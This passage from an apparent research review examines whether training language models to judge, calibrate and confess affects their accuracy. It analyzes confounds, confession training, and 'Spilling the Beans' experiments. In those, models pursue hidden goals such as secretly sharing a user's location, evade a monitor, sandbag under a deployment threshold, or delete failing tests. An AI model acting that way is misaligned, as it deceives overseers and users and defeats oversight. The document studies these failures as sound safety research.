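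| Science problems | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |
| Hard | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |

The criticism also helped in training. Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under correctness-only training and let it practice with the trained critic. On hard math problems, its first-attempt accuracy without the critic rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while more correctness-only training added nothing. The gain is large, but the solver was still rewarded only for right answers, and the critic was just a training aid.

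Facts differ from math because there may be no steps to check. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to recognize a correct fact before they can produce it, and that recognition survives later training better. But after a fact is updated, a model may accept both the old answer and the new one. Fact-checking habits also transfer poorly. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), models trained on another model family's checking examples kept answering when they should have abstained.

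### Whether solving teaches judging

If judging improves solving, solving might be expected to improve judging, but the evidence for that is weaker. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked their models to judge solutions written by another model, and measured how often the verdicts were right:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness-only | Verdict-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
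| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Correctness-only training had almost no effect on the smallest model's verdicts and made the 3B model's verdicts worse. But it improved the 7B model's verdicts nearly as much as verdict training did. Wu and Raghunathan also saw a slight improvement in their 8B model.

Models' verdicts on their own answers look worse. Pan and colleagues found that training a 7B model only for correctness lowered its share of right verdicts from 50.5% to 46.6%. The model solved 41.7% of the problems, so it would have scored 58.3% by rejecting every answer it gave.

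By the same arithmetic, a high score can be unimpressive. Pan and colleagues' own 1.5B model judged 91.7% of its 2024 AIME answers correctly, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 95.4%. Its 81.0% on MATH500 is better evidence of skill at judging answers. It solved 56.8% of those problems, so giving every answer the same verdict would have scored at most 56.8%.

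### Detecting an error and disclosing it

A model needs self-knowledge both to judge answers and to be honest, but it can notice an error and still hide it. In most of these experiments, researchers show the model a solution and ask whether it is correct, and the model loses nothing by answering "wrong." A coding agent that has just told a customer the work is finished would have to retract that claim to admit an error.

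Suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs, 40 of which fail. It notices none of the failures and reports 100 successes, so it makes 40 false reports, all sincere. After verdict training, it notices 30 of the failures and manages to fix 15. If it still reports 100 successes, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working repairs | 60 | 75 |
| False reports | 40 | 25 |
| False reports the agent knows are false | 0 | 15 |

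The agent is now more capable and makes fewer false statements, but it has started lying. Disclosing the 15 known failures wouldn't raise the number of working repairs, so all of the spillover in this example comes from detecting errors.

An experiment by Chen, Ma and colleagues suggests that real training can work this way. They trained one version of their model on reversed verdicts, so that it approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones. Another version learned to label solutions "North" or "South." Both versions' reasoning became much shorter, and their accuracy held steady or rose slightly, as with truthful verdicts. Training on random verdicts didn't shorten the reasoning. To get these results, the model had to learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it didn't have to label them truthfully.

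The argument that a laboratory could train a model to check its answers without training it to report honestly is probably right for verdicts. The reversed model isn't quite lying, though, because anyone who knew about the reversal could interpret its verdicts correctly. A model that hides errors only when disclosing them would put it at a disadvantage is harder to interpret.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to directly train a model to disclose flaws in the mathematical proofs it writes. When asked to assess a proof it had just written, the model tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. It could improve its proofs when someone else pointed out the problems. These results don't show whether the model missed the flaws or noticed them and didn't report them. One test would be to show it the same proof later, presented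 as someone else's work. If it then found the flaws, poor skill would be a less likely explanation for its earlier claim.

The researchers gave the proof 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. If the proof is worthless, the model earns up to 0.24 points for admitting the flaws and nothing for claiming success. The model could also give its proof the right score for invented reasons, so another model checks whether the reported flaws exist.

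The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real flaws in its proof. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a version without the reward for self-assessment, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed to either result.

The reward also depends on the checking model being right. If the checker passes a flawed proof, the model that wrote it earns up to 1 point for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76, about a quarter less, for admitting the flaw.

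## Other explanations for the accuracy gains

When honesty training beat correctness-only training on accuracy, the difference was usually one to four points. Differences this small could also come from longer answers, extra computing power, quirks of one model family, or luck.

### Longer answers

Damani and colleagues' 2.3-point gain on unfamiliar tests came with longer responses, and models often do better when they write out more reasoning. To see what the extra text contributed, the researchers tested both of their HotpotQA-trained models with and without an instruction to analyze their uncertainty:

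| Training | Uncertainty analysis | Accuracy on six other tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | Yes | 56.2% | 300 |
| Calibration reward | No | 56.5% | 179 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 52.6% | 221 |
| Correctness only | No | 53.9% | 142 |

Total length doesn't explain the gain, because the calibrated model without the analysis was 3.9 points more accurate than the correctness-only model with the analysis, and it used fewer tokens.

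But the models write the analysis after the answer, so it can't improve the answer. Reasoning done beforehand matters more, and the calibrated model may still do more of it. When neither model wrote an analysis, the calibrated model used 37 more tokens. Some of these probably went to stating its confidence, but others may have been reasoning.

The scores on individual tests fit this possibility:

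| Test | Untrained | Correctness only | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 46.8% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 73.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% |
| Average of the other four | 49.9% | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Nearly all of the gain is in math, where written steps help most. HotpotQA questions have short answers, and the correctness-only model averaged 92 tokens on them. It may have learned to reason too briefly for math, which would explain why it did worse on MATH500 than before training. If the calibration reward only kept the model from becoming so terse, better self-knowledge contributed little to the gain. Counting only the tokens before the answer would help test this explanation.

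Length is a poor explanation for the gains from training on verdicts, since those models mostly wrote shorter answers.

### Computing power

Longer responses also take more computation to train on. Damani and colleagues gave both models the same questions, with 32 attempts at each. After training, responses to HotpotQA questions averaged 249 tokens with the calibration reward and 92 without it, so the calibrated model's training probably used much more computation. Giving the correctness-only model an equal amount might have raised its GSM8K score further. It is harder to see how more training would have helped on MATH500, where training had already lowered that model's score by 8 points.

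Chen, Wang and colleagues trained all their models for 1,000 steps. Correctness-only training generated 1,024 solutions per step, and verdict-only training generated the same number of solutions and about as many verdicts. The verdicts could have given verdict-only training an unfair advantage if they made it generate more text overall. They probably did for the 1.5B model, whose solutions were still about three-quarters as long after verdict training. The 7B model's solutions were only a quarter as long, so its verdict training may have generated less text overall.

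Extra computing power is unlikely to explain all of the benefit of learning to judge answers. The best evidence is Singh and colleagues' programming experiment, where joint training did better even with the same amount of generated text. Damani and colleagues' experiment has no comparable control.

### Qwen models and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-focused model, with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewards like this often produced no gains in Llama 3 or OLMo 2. So when a Qwen model improves, the improvement may not be due to what was rewarded.

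Shao, Li and colleagues traced the accuracy gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much each update can raise the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a word with a 50% chance can rise to 60%, but a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit, reasoning in computer code without running it, rose from 65% of responses to over 90%.

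Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer test. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, but random rewards didn't.

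But memorization can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama models and argued that the bias from clipping is too small to produce them. They also argued that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

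Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got gains from random rewards with OLMo-2 on newly generated problems. OLMo-2's developers published copies of the model saved throughout its training. Mao and colleagues trained two of these copies on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later copy gained more on average. This suggests that the effect depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the responses it sees. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open.

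These results mainly weaken comparisons between honesty-trained models and the untrained model. Comparisons with correctness-only training are more reliable, because both versions start with the same tendencies and memorized answers. But one kind of training might still preserve or bring out memorized answers better than the other. Damani and colleagues found their gain with Qwen2.5-7B, which could complete 21.2% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of the text. The gain didn't reappear when they trained OLMo-2 or Qwen3-8B.

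Chen, Wang and colleagues' best method, which alternates between solving and judging, can be checked against the same memorization figures. For the 7B model:

| Test | Problems Qwen2.5-7B completed from memory | Gain over correctness-only training |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7% | +2.7 |
| MATH500 | 21.2% | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | +2.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4% | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | −0.4 |

The gains were larger on the tests the model had partly memorized, which hints that memorization may explain some of the improvement. The evidence is weak because the differences are small, the memorization figures come from a slightly different version of the model, and the pattern does not appear in the 1.5B and 3B models.

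The gains reported by Chen, Wang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, Duo and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all come from Qwen models. Using a newer Qwen may not avoid memorization, since *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of it in Qwen3-8B. In the studies that also trained Llama, OLMo or Cohere models, honesty training usually scored below correctness-only training. The exceptions were small, such as Lee and Lee's 1.7-point gain outside math with Llama.

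### Chance

Suppose two models answer about 55% of questions correctly, and one is truly 2 points better. By the usual convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number of questions needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.02² ≈ 9,700 per model

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

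Researchers usually give both models the same questions, which takes fewer. What counts then is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If that share is 20%, the test needs about 3,900 questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900

If the share is 10%, it needs about 2,000 problems. Detecting a 1-point difference takes roughly four times as many in each case. MATH500 has 500 problems, and each year's AIME has 30.

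Luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the accuracy gain Damani and colleagues found, because their six unfamiliar tests have 9,813 questions in total. The gain is more than two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), even if we treat the two models' answers as independent. But their average gives each test equal weight, so 448 science questions count as much as 4,326 factual ones. If every question counted equally, the gain would be 0.9 points instead of 2.3.

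Luck also affects training. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as which responses the model samples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models of different quality. Damani and colleagues report bootstrap intervals, which are error margins that account for the choice of questions but not for variation between seeds.

A single training run can be misleading. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the same OLMo-2 copy 16 times with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and reached 80% in the best run, but the average gain across all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

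Training with informative rewards should be much steadier than this. But even if accuracy across repeated runs had a standard deviation of just 1 point, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 2 points about 16% of the time. Researchers would then need about six runs of each method to reliably detect a true 2-point difference.

### Model size

Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results for the two larger ones differ. Learning to judge and then solve helped Duo and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the calibration reward lowered the accuracy of Finlay and colleagues' Cohere model of the same size.

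Larger models might gain more from honesty training if they have more self-knowledge, or less if they already catch most of the errors they can. We may not be able to tell which from their current scores. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo-2 copies of the same size that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After training with the same reward for right answers, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. If models with the same size and score can respond so differently, results from a 7B model are a weak guide to how a much larger one would respond.

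### Weak baselines and selective reporting

A gain can also be overstated if the model's starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official figures, and argued that part of the reported gains came from testing the models poorly before training.

A change in answer format can explain some accuracy gains. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a science question that a model answered correctly before and after training. The untrained model stated the answer in a sentence, while the trained one put it in a box, as math papers often do. Grading software that looks only in the box would mark the first answer wrong.

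Lyu regraded the outputs of four pairs of 7B models, each pair being a model before and after correctness-only training on math. On multiple-choice tests outside math, the average gain was 22.5 points with standard grading software but only 4.0 points with software that recognized answers in either format, so most of the measured gain came from formatting. For a 32B pair trained differently, almost none of the gain came from formatting.

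Formatting should be less of a problem when researchers compare two trained models. Damani and colleagues rewarded both of their models for following a set format, and prompted a model again when they couldn't find an answer in its output. Formatting still mattered in one case, where the math-trained model put unrelated numbers in the answer field.

Researchers may also try several methods and publish the one that scores best. Suppose five methods are equally good, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 1.2 points better than it is, which is as large as many of the gains from training models to check their answers.

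Damani and colleagues report their unfavorable results, including the loss of accuracy with OLMo-2. But the opening figure of their paper shows the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the four experiments with a clear gain in accuracy on unfamiliar tests. A reader who looked only at that figure would get too favorable an impression.

### How the studies compare

The table covers the main studies that found a gain over correctness-only training:

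| Study | Compared with | Models | Training runs per setting | Equal computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Untrained and correctness-only | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2 7B | One reported | No |
| Lee and Lee | Untrained and correctness-only | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-8B | Unclear | Unclear |
| Arora and colleagues (Minesweeper) | Success-only | Qwen3-4B | One reported | Same number of steps |
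| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Correctness-only | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B | One reported | Same number of steps |
| Pan and colleagues | Untrained and correctness-only | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duo and colleagues | Untrained and correctness-only | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Unclear | Same number of steps |

Arora and colleagues did use three seeds in their maze experiment, but that involved a small network rather than a language model.

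### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would train four versions of each model on the same questions, with the same total amount of generated text:

| Version | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Correctness-only | Right answers |
| Honest | Right answers, plus confidence that matches whether the answer is right |
| Sham | Right answers, plus confidence that matches whether the answer to some other, randomly chosen question is right |
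| Reweighted | Right answers, with more weight on questions the model usually gets right |

The sham version states its confidence in the same format as the honest one, but it learns nothing about which of its answers are right, so it can do no better than state its average accuracy every time. The reweighted version controls for the calibration reward favoring improvement on easier questions, which could change accuracy even if self-knowledge has no effect.

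The experiment should include at least three model families, each in a small and a large size. Six runs of each of the four versions on six models makes 144 training runs, which would be expensive for the larger models. The test should have about 10,000 questions written after the models' release, all graded by the same software. The researchers should announce their main measure in advance.

If the honest version is the most accurate in every model family, the gain comes from the honesty reward. If the sham version does just as well, the gain comes from the format or the extra text. If the reweighted version does, it comes from the emphasis on easier questions. If the honest version is the most accurate only among Qwen models, that would suggest the gain depends on something particular to Qwen.

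The same design works for verdicts, with a coin flip determining which ones receive the sham reward. Chen, Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random verdicts, and it suggests that the content of the verdicts matters.

A laboratory deciding what to fund would need a fifth version, made by a separate team with the same budget and freedom to raise accuracy however it likes. The honesty-trained version could be more accurate than the other three and still less accurate than that one.

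## Training models to admit misconduct and to resist lying

Most of the training so far rewards models for reporting uncertainty and mistakes, which they often have little reason to hide. Safety depends more on reports that a model has a reason to falsify. For example, a coding agent that has deleted three failing tests could lose the reward for a finished job if it admits doing so.

### Confessions

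OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove the cost of admitting misconduct. After the model has answered, a new instruction asks it for a confession that lists:

- every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- whether the answer met each one, with reasons
- any uncertainties or judgment calls

A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for confessing.

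In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making sure the count was right, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, it reported failing to meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models at the time, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That isn't the share of misconduct that the confessions missed, which depends on how often the model misbehaved. With some invented rates of misbehavior:

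| Misbehaved | Misbehaved without confessing | Share of misconduct missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 7% |

A model could also try to fool the judge that scores its confession, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on the task. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But a model that confesses truthfully can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check that claim much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

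In an OpenAI test, a weak judge scored both a model's answers and its confessions on word-count tasks. The model learned to trick the judge about its answers, which got worse, but its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues gives scores for the model's main tasks, so they don't show whether confession training reduces capability. The separate rewards remove the incentive to change the main answer, but training the confession can still change it because the same parameters produce both. Dietz and colleagues' honest persona, described earlier, avoids this by using separate parameters.

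There is also little reason to expect confession training to make a model more capable. The model confesses after it answers, and OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not prevent it. A developer could use confessions to find and fix faulty training tasks, which might improve later models, but that would take further work.

Confessions use computing power too. The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, so a laboratory can add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning rather than only to a few special exercises. Barak and colleagues like this because spending on confessions could then grow with spending on capability, though confessions would also become more expensive as a result.

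### Whether there was any dishonesty to remove

Critics of the experiment point out that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. When OpenAI's researchers examined the cases where the untrained model failed to confess, they found no deliberate omissions. If the model wasn't lying in its confessions, the training can't have taught it to stop lying, and may only have made it more thorough.

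The researchers agreed that they had chosen tests to provoke misbehavior rather than dishonest confessions, and that thoroughness might explain the improvement. But they doubted that the model had merely learned to please its judge, because they scored the tests with different instructions from those used in training. They also pointed to the word-count experiment, where the model learned to cheat, though no one intended it to, and still became more likely to confess. The critics replied that it might have confessed just as well without the confession reward. OpenAI hadn't trained a version without that reward, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they're right.

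Barak and colleagues' later analysis used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, this training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken a rule, and less likely to say it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Full confessions appeared to become less common after training. When the model failed to confess fully, it usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But the motive matters most to a safety team, because accidental and deliberate failures call for very different responses.

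The reward may also encourage silence about subtle misconduct. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering without being told, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. If both outcomes carry the same penalty, the model does better by confessing to something minor and leaving out the tampering. Disclosure is the better choice only if the penalty for an omission is more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood explanation. OpenAI's researchers have said they are working on heavier penalties for omissions and on giving the judge more computing power.

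A team at Anthropic came closer to the test the critics wanted, because some of its models really were lying. The team had trained them to lie about particular facts, then trained them to report honestly on unrelated matters. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test, three of which used models trained to lie.

The Anthropic team also tried something like a confession, giving the model a marked section of its response reserved for honest statements. The model lied about the same facts there. None of the team's attempts to train the model to be honest in this section worked better than training it to be honest in its ordinary replies. This is a reason to doubt that confessions work because they have a separate section, although OpenAI used a different training method.

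### Learning to admit a lie

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) tests whether training a model to admit small errors also teaches it to disclose something more serious. The method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions. Each appears twice in the training examples, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The method trains OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it deliberately teaches the model to answer the questions falsely half the time.

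The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, each with a goal they instructed it to keep secret. In one, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and what it was.

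The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal. After the training, the model's answers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that is 1 when a model admits every hidden goal and never admits one it doesn't have. Follow-up questions got the trained model to reveal between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. The researchers also gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second goal, but on three of the four tasks it revealed about as much as before.

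The training changed what the model admitted but not what it did. It pursued the hidden goals and evaded a monitoring model as successfully as before. The equivalent for a coding agent would be still deleting the tests but admitting it when asked.

Li and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on graduate-level science questions, competition math or Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert questions), as long as they told the model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the model tended to give short answers like those in its training examples, and did worse.

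Obedience declined more. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. This is a drawback for any company that builds a product on the model, and it also makes the main result harder to interpret. The developer told the model to keep its goal secret, so a less obedient model would disclose more even if it were no more honest. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the disclosures but probably wasn't the main cause.

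A laboratory can avoid these drawbacks by leaving the model that does the work unchanged. The researchers had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then showed the transcripts to the trained version and questioned it. The trained version detected hidden goals slightly less well than before and revealed fewer details, and the cover story now hurt its performance, but it still did much better than the untrained model.

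### The cost in factual accuracy

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported a side effect that earlier tests had missed. They gave several models simple factual questions that the untrained GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and the model from *Spilling the Beans* got 43% of them wrong. It had learned to say false things, and did so on questions much like the ones in its training.

The earlier paper based its claim of little harm on hard exams, which are very different from short school questions. A laboratory that checked only those exams would have released a model that got simple facts wrong nearly half the time.

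The researchers tried to fix this by changing where the wrong answers came from. One version of the training used false answers that GPT-4.1 never gave by itself, as the original method did. Another used mistakes that it really made. They measured honesty by giving the model an answer, telling it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asking whether the answer was true. The last column shows how much more often the model admitted to an error when there was one, in percentage points:

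| Wrong answers used in training | Errors on simple facts | Honesty under pressure to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 9% | About 5 |
| The model's own mistakes | 11% | 5 |
| Answers it would never give | 48% | 48 |

Training on the model's own mistakes nearly eliminated the harm, but it also eliminated the benefit on this test. On tasks with hidden goals, the model trained this way did much worse than the one trained on invented answers. All three models, including the untrained one, confessed readily when there was no pressure to conceal anything, so a laboratory that tested only that easy case would have seen no difference between them.

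Honesty and capability seem to trade off, at least with this method. The training that made the model candid also made it unreliable, and the researchers conclude that it is suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use. The evidence is limited to one model and mostly one training run per version. The results in the two columns may also come from models trained on slightly different data, because the fact test used only the versions trained on free-form questions.

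The cause is unclear. Chaurasia and colleagues tested one obvious explanation, that a model believes its own mistakes and so learns nothing about admitting a lie from admitting them. If that were the problem, mistakes the model made rarely should have worked better than ones it made most of the time, but both did about equally badly. Until someone finds the cause, it is hard to say whether another method could keep the candor without the false answers.

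### Training against lying under pressure

Developers can also train a model not to lie in the first place. These methods reward honest answers or train the model to imitate them, so they don't need to teach it to say false things, and they seem to reduce capability less.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B using detectors that pick up signs of dishonesty in its internal activity. On MASK, which pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, its honesty score rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on the detector. Average performance on general knowledge, grade-school math and following instructions stayed about the same.

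For each model, the study reports the version that was most honest on MASK among those that kept at least 95% of their original performance, so the results exclude large performance losses. This selection also inflates the honesty scores a little, because the researchers chose each version using the same 100 questions they report scores on. Chance alone could easily move a score by 5 points on a test that size, but not by 28.

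In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways of training small models to reduce ten alignment problems, including deception. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed methods, tried each for about half an hour, and built on whichever scored best. For deception, they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B.

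The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores on tests drawn from MASK. It trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure, and to correct false claims planted in a request. The training included matching examples with true claims, which kept the model from contradicting everything. The method's score is probably somewhat inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, but the method the researchers chose for further testing also made the model more honest on a deception test that the agents never saw.

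The agents' methods made the models worse at following instructions. On a test of 200 prompts, such as requests for a particular format, scores fell for all ten problems. For five of them, including deception, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, or 19 to 24 prompts. The deception score fell even though the agents' best method for that problem included practice at following format instructions to protect this ability.

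None of these drops was statistically significant individually. The researchers rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's, which with 200 prompts requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. They write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged." But all ten scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for several of the models having started from the same untrained one. The training probably lowers capability, but the test was too small to measure the effect for any single problem.

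Both studies compare the honest model only with the same model before training, not with one that received ordinary capability training instead.

### Training many good traits at once

OpenAI made that comparison in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power. They trained one on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing any of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, willingness to accept correction, and fairness. In one conversation, a user asks about a medical study the model cited earlier, and the model is rewarded for withdrawing the claim because it can't verify the study.

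The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behavior, by 9.1 points on average across all of them. The gains included MASK and a test of deceptive tool use, although the training hadn't covered honesty about tools. It was significantly worse on three tests. It also did at least as well on every test of capability:

| Test | Standard training | With trait training | Difference |
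|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 |
| Competition math (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 |

The science and software gains are statistically significant, but the other two could be chance. These are some of the largest gains over ordinary training in any of the studies so far. They came from replacing a small part of the usual training rather than adding to it, so the alignment tax is negative on these figures.

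The researchers rewarded all fifteen traits together, and only some of them concern honesty, so we can't tell how much honesty contributed to the capability gains. The software gain, for example, might come from cheating less rather than from admitting to it. The trait-trained model was less likely to exploit faulty tests, and a model that tries to fix the code is more likely to pass hidden tests than one that games the visible ones.

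Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model showed no significant improvement on a selection of safety and health tests, so the gains there depended on the reward and not just the conversations. But the capability figures compare the trait-trained model only with standard training, so the extra points in science and software could come from practice on demanding conversations about medicine, engineering and law.

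The model also refused requests almost twice as often, which customers may notice. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests. Most of the safety gains remained when the researchers looked only at cases where both models answered, so refusals don't explain them.

### Whether one kind of honesty leads to another

If training a model to be more honest about uncertainty also made it more honest about misconduct, a laboratory could train the first, which its customers want, and get the second at little extra cost. The studies in this section give mixed evidence on whether this happens, and none tests it directly by training a model only for calibration and then measuring whether it admits misconduct.

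Some kinds of training carry over to situations the training didn't cover. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on good behavior only in conversations about health, again using 5% of the training mix. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of cheating at programming and of deception in written reasoning. In *Spilling the Beans*, training models to admit errors on school questions also made them more likely to admit secret goals.

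But before that training, good behavior on one test only weakly predicted good behavior on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 safety tests and found an average correlation of 0.11 between tests, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own measure of good traits did better, with an average correlation of 0.25, and tracked some tests closely, including one of factual accuracy and one of deception.

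An experiment by Li and colleagues gives a more specific reason to doubt that calibration training would carry over. They collected very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests it believed that answer. They trained one copy to say, accurately, that the answer was false, and another to say it was true, which was inaccurate but matched what the model seemed to believe. The first copy lost most of its ability to disclose hidden goals, while the second kept much of it.

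So the lesson that carried over seems to have been to say what you believe, rather than what is true. Calibration training rewards confidence that matches the outcome, whatever the model believed. This rewards a model for saying what it believes when it knows it is unsure, but penalizes it for doing so when it is confidently wrong. Calibration training might therefore teach some candor, though less than training aimed directly at it.

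A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could take a model trained for calibration and one trained only for correctness, such as the pairs Damani and colleagues made, and show both the same records of misconduct as if the records were their own. They would then give each model a reason to hide the misconduct and ask it what happened. Both models need to see the same records because a model that cheats less often would otherwise have less to admit.

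## Whether capability training makes models more honest

If training a model to solve harder problems also taught it to report honestly on itself, a laboratory could spend its whole budget on capability and still get honesty. Training that rewards only correct answers gives little reason to expect this, because it doesn't reward honest reports. But rewards don't determine everything a model learns, and a model that reasons better might also notice more often that it can't answer.

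### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background information from ordinary math and science problems.

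When a question called for abstaining, two reasoning models did so 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on math and science, the subjects they had trained for, and often invented information that the questions left out. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and got worse on another.

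Both reasoning models had learned mostly by imitating worked solutions, so this comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. To study that, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Imitating good answers and then training on preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing details. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse. The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers teaches a model to give definite answers to every question.

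Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

### Overconfidence from the training method

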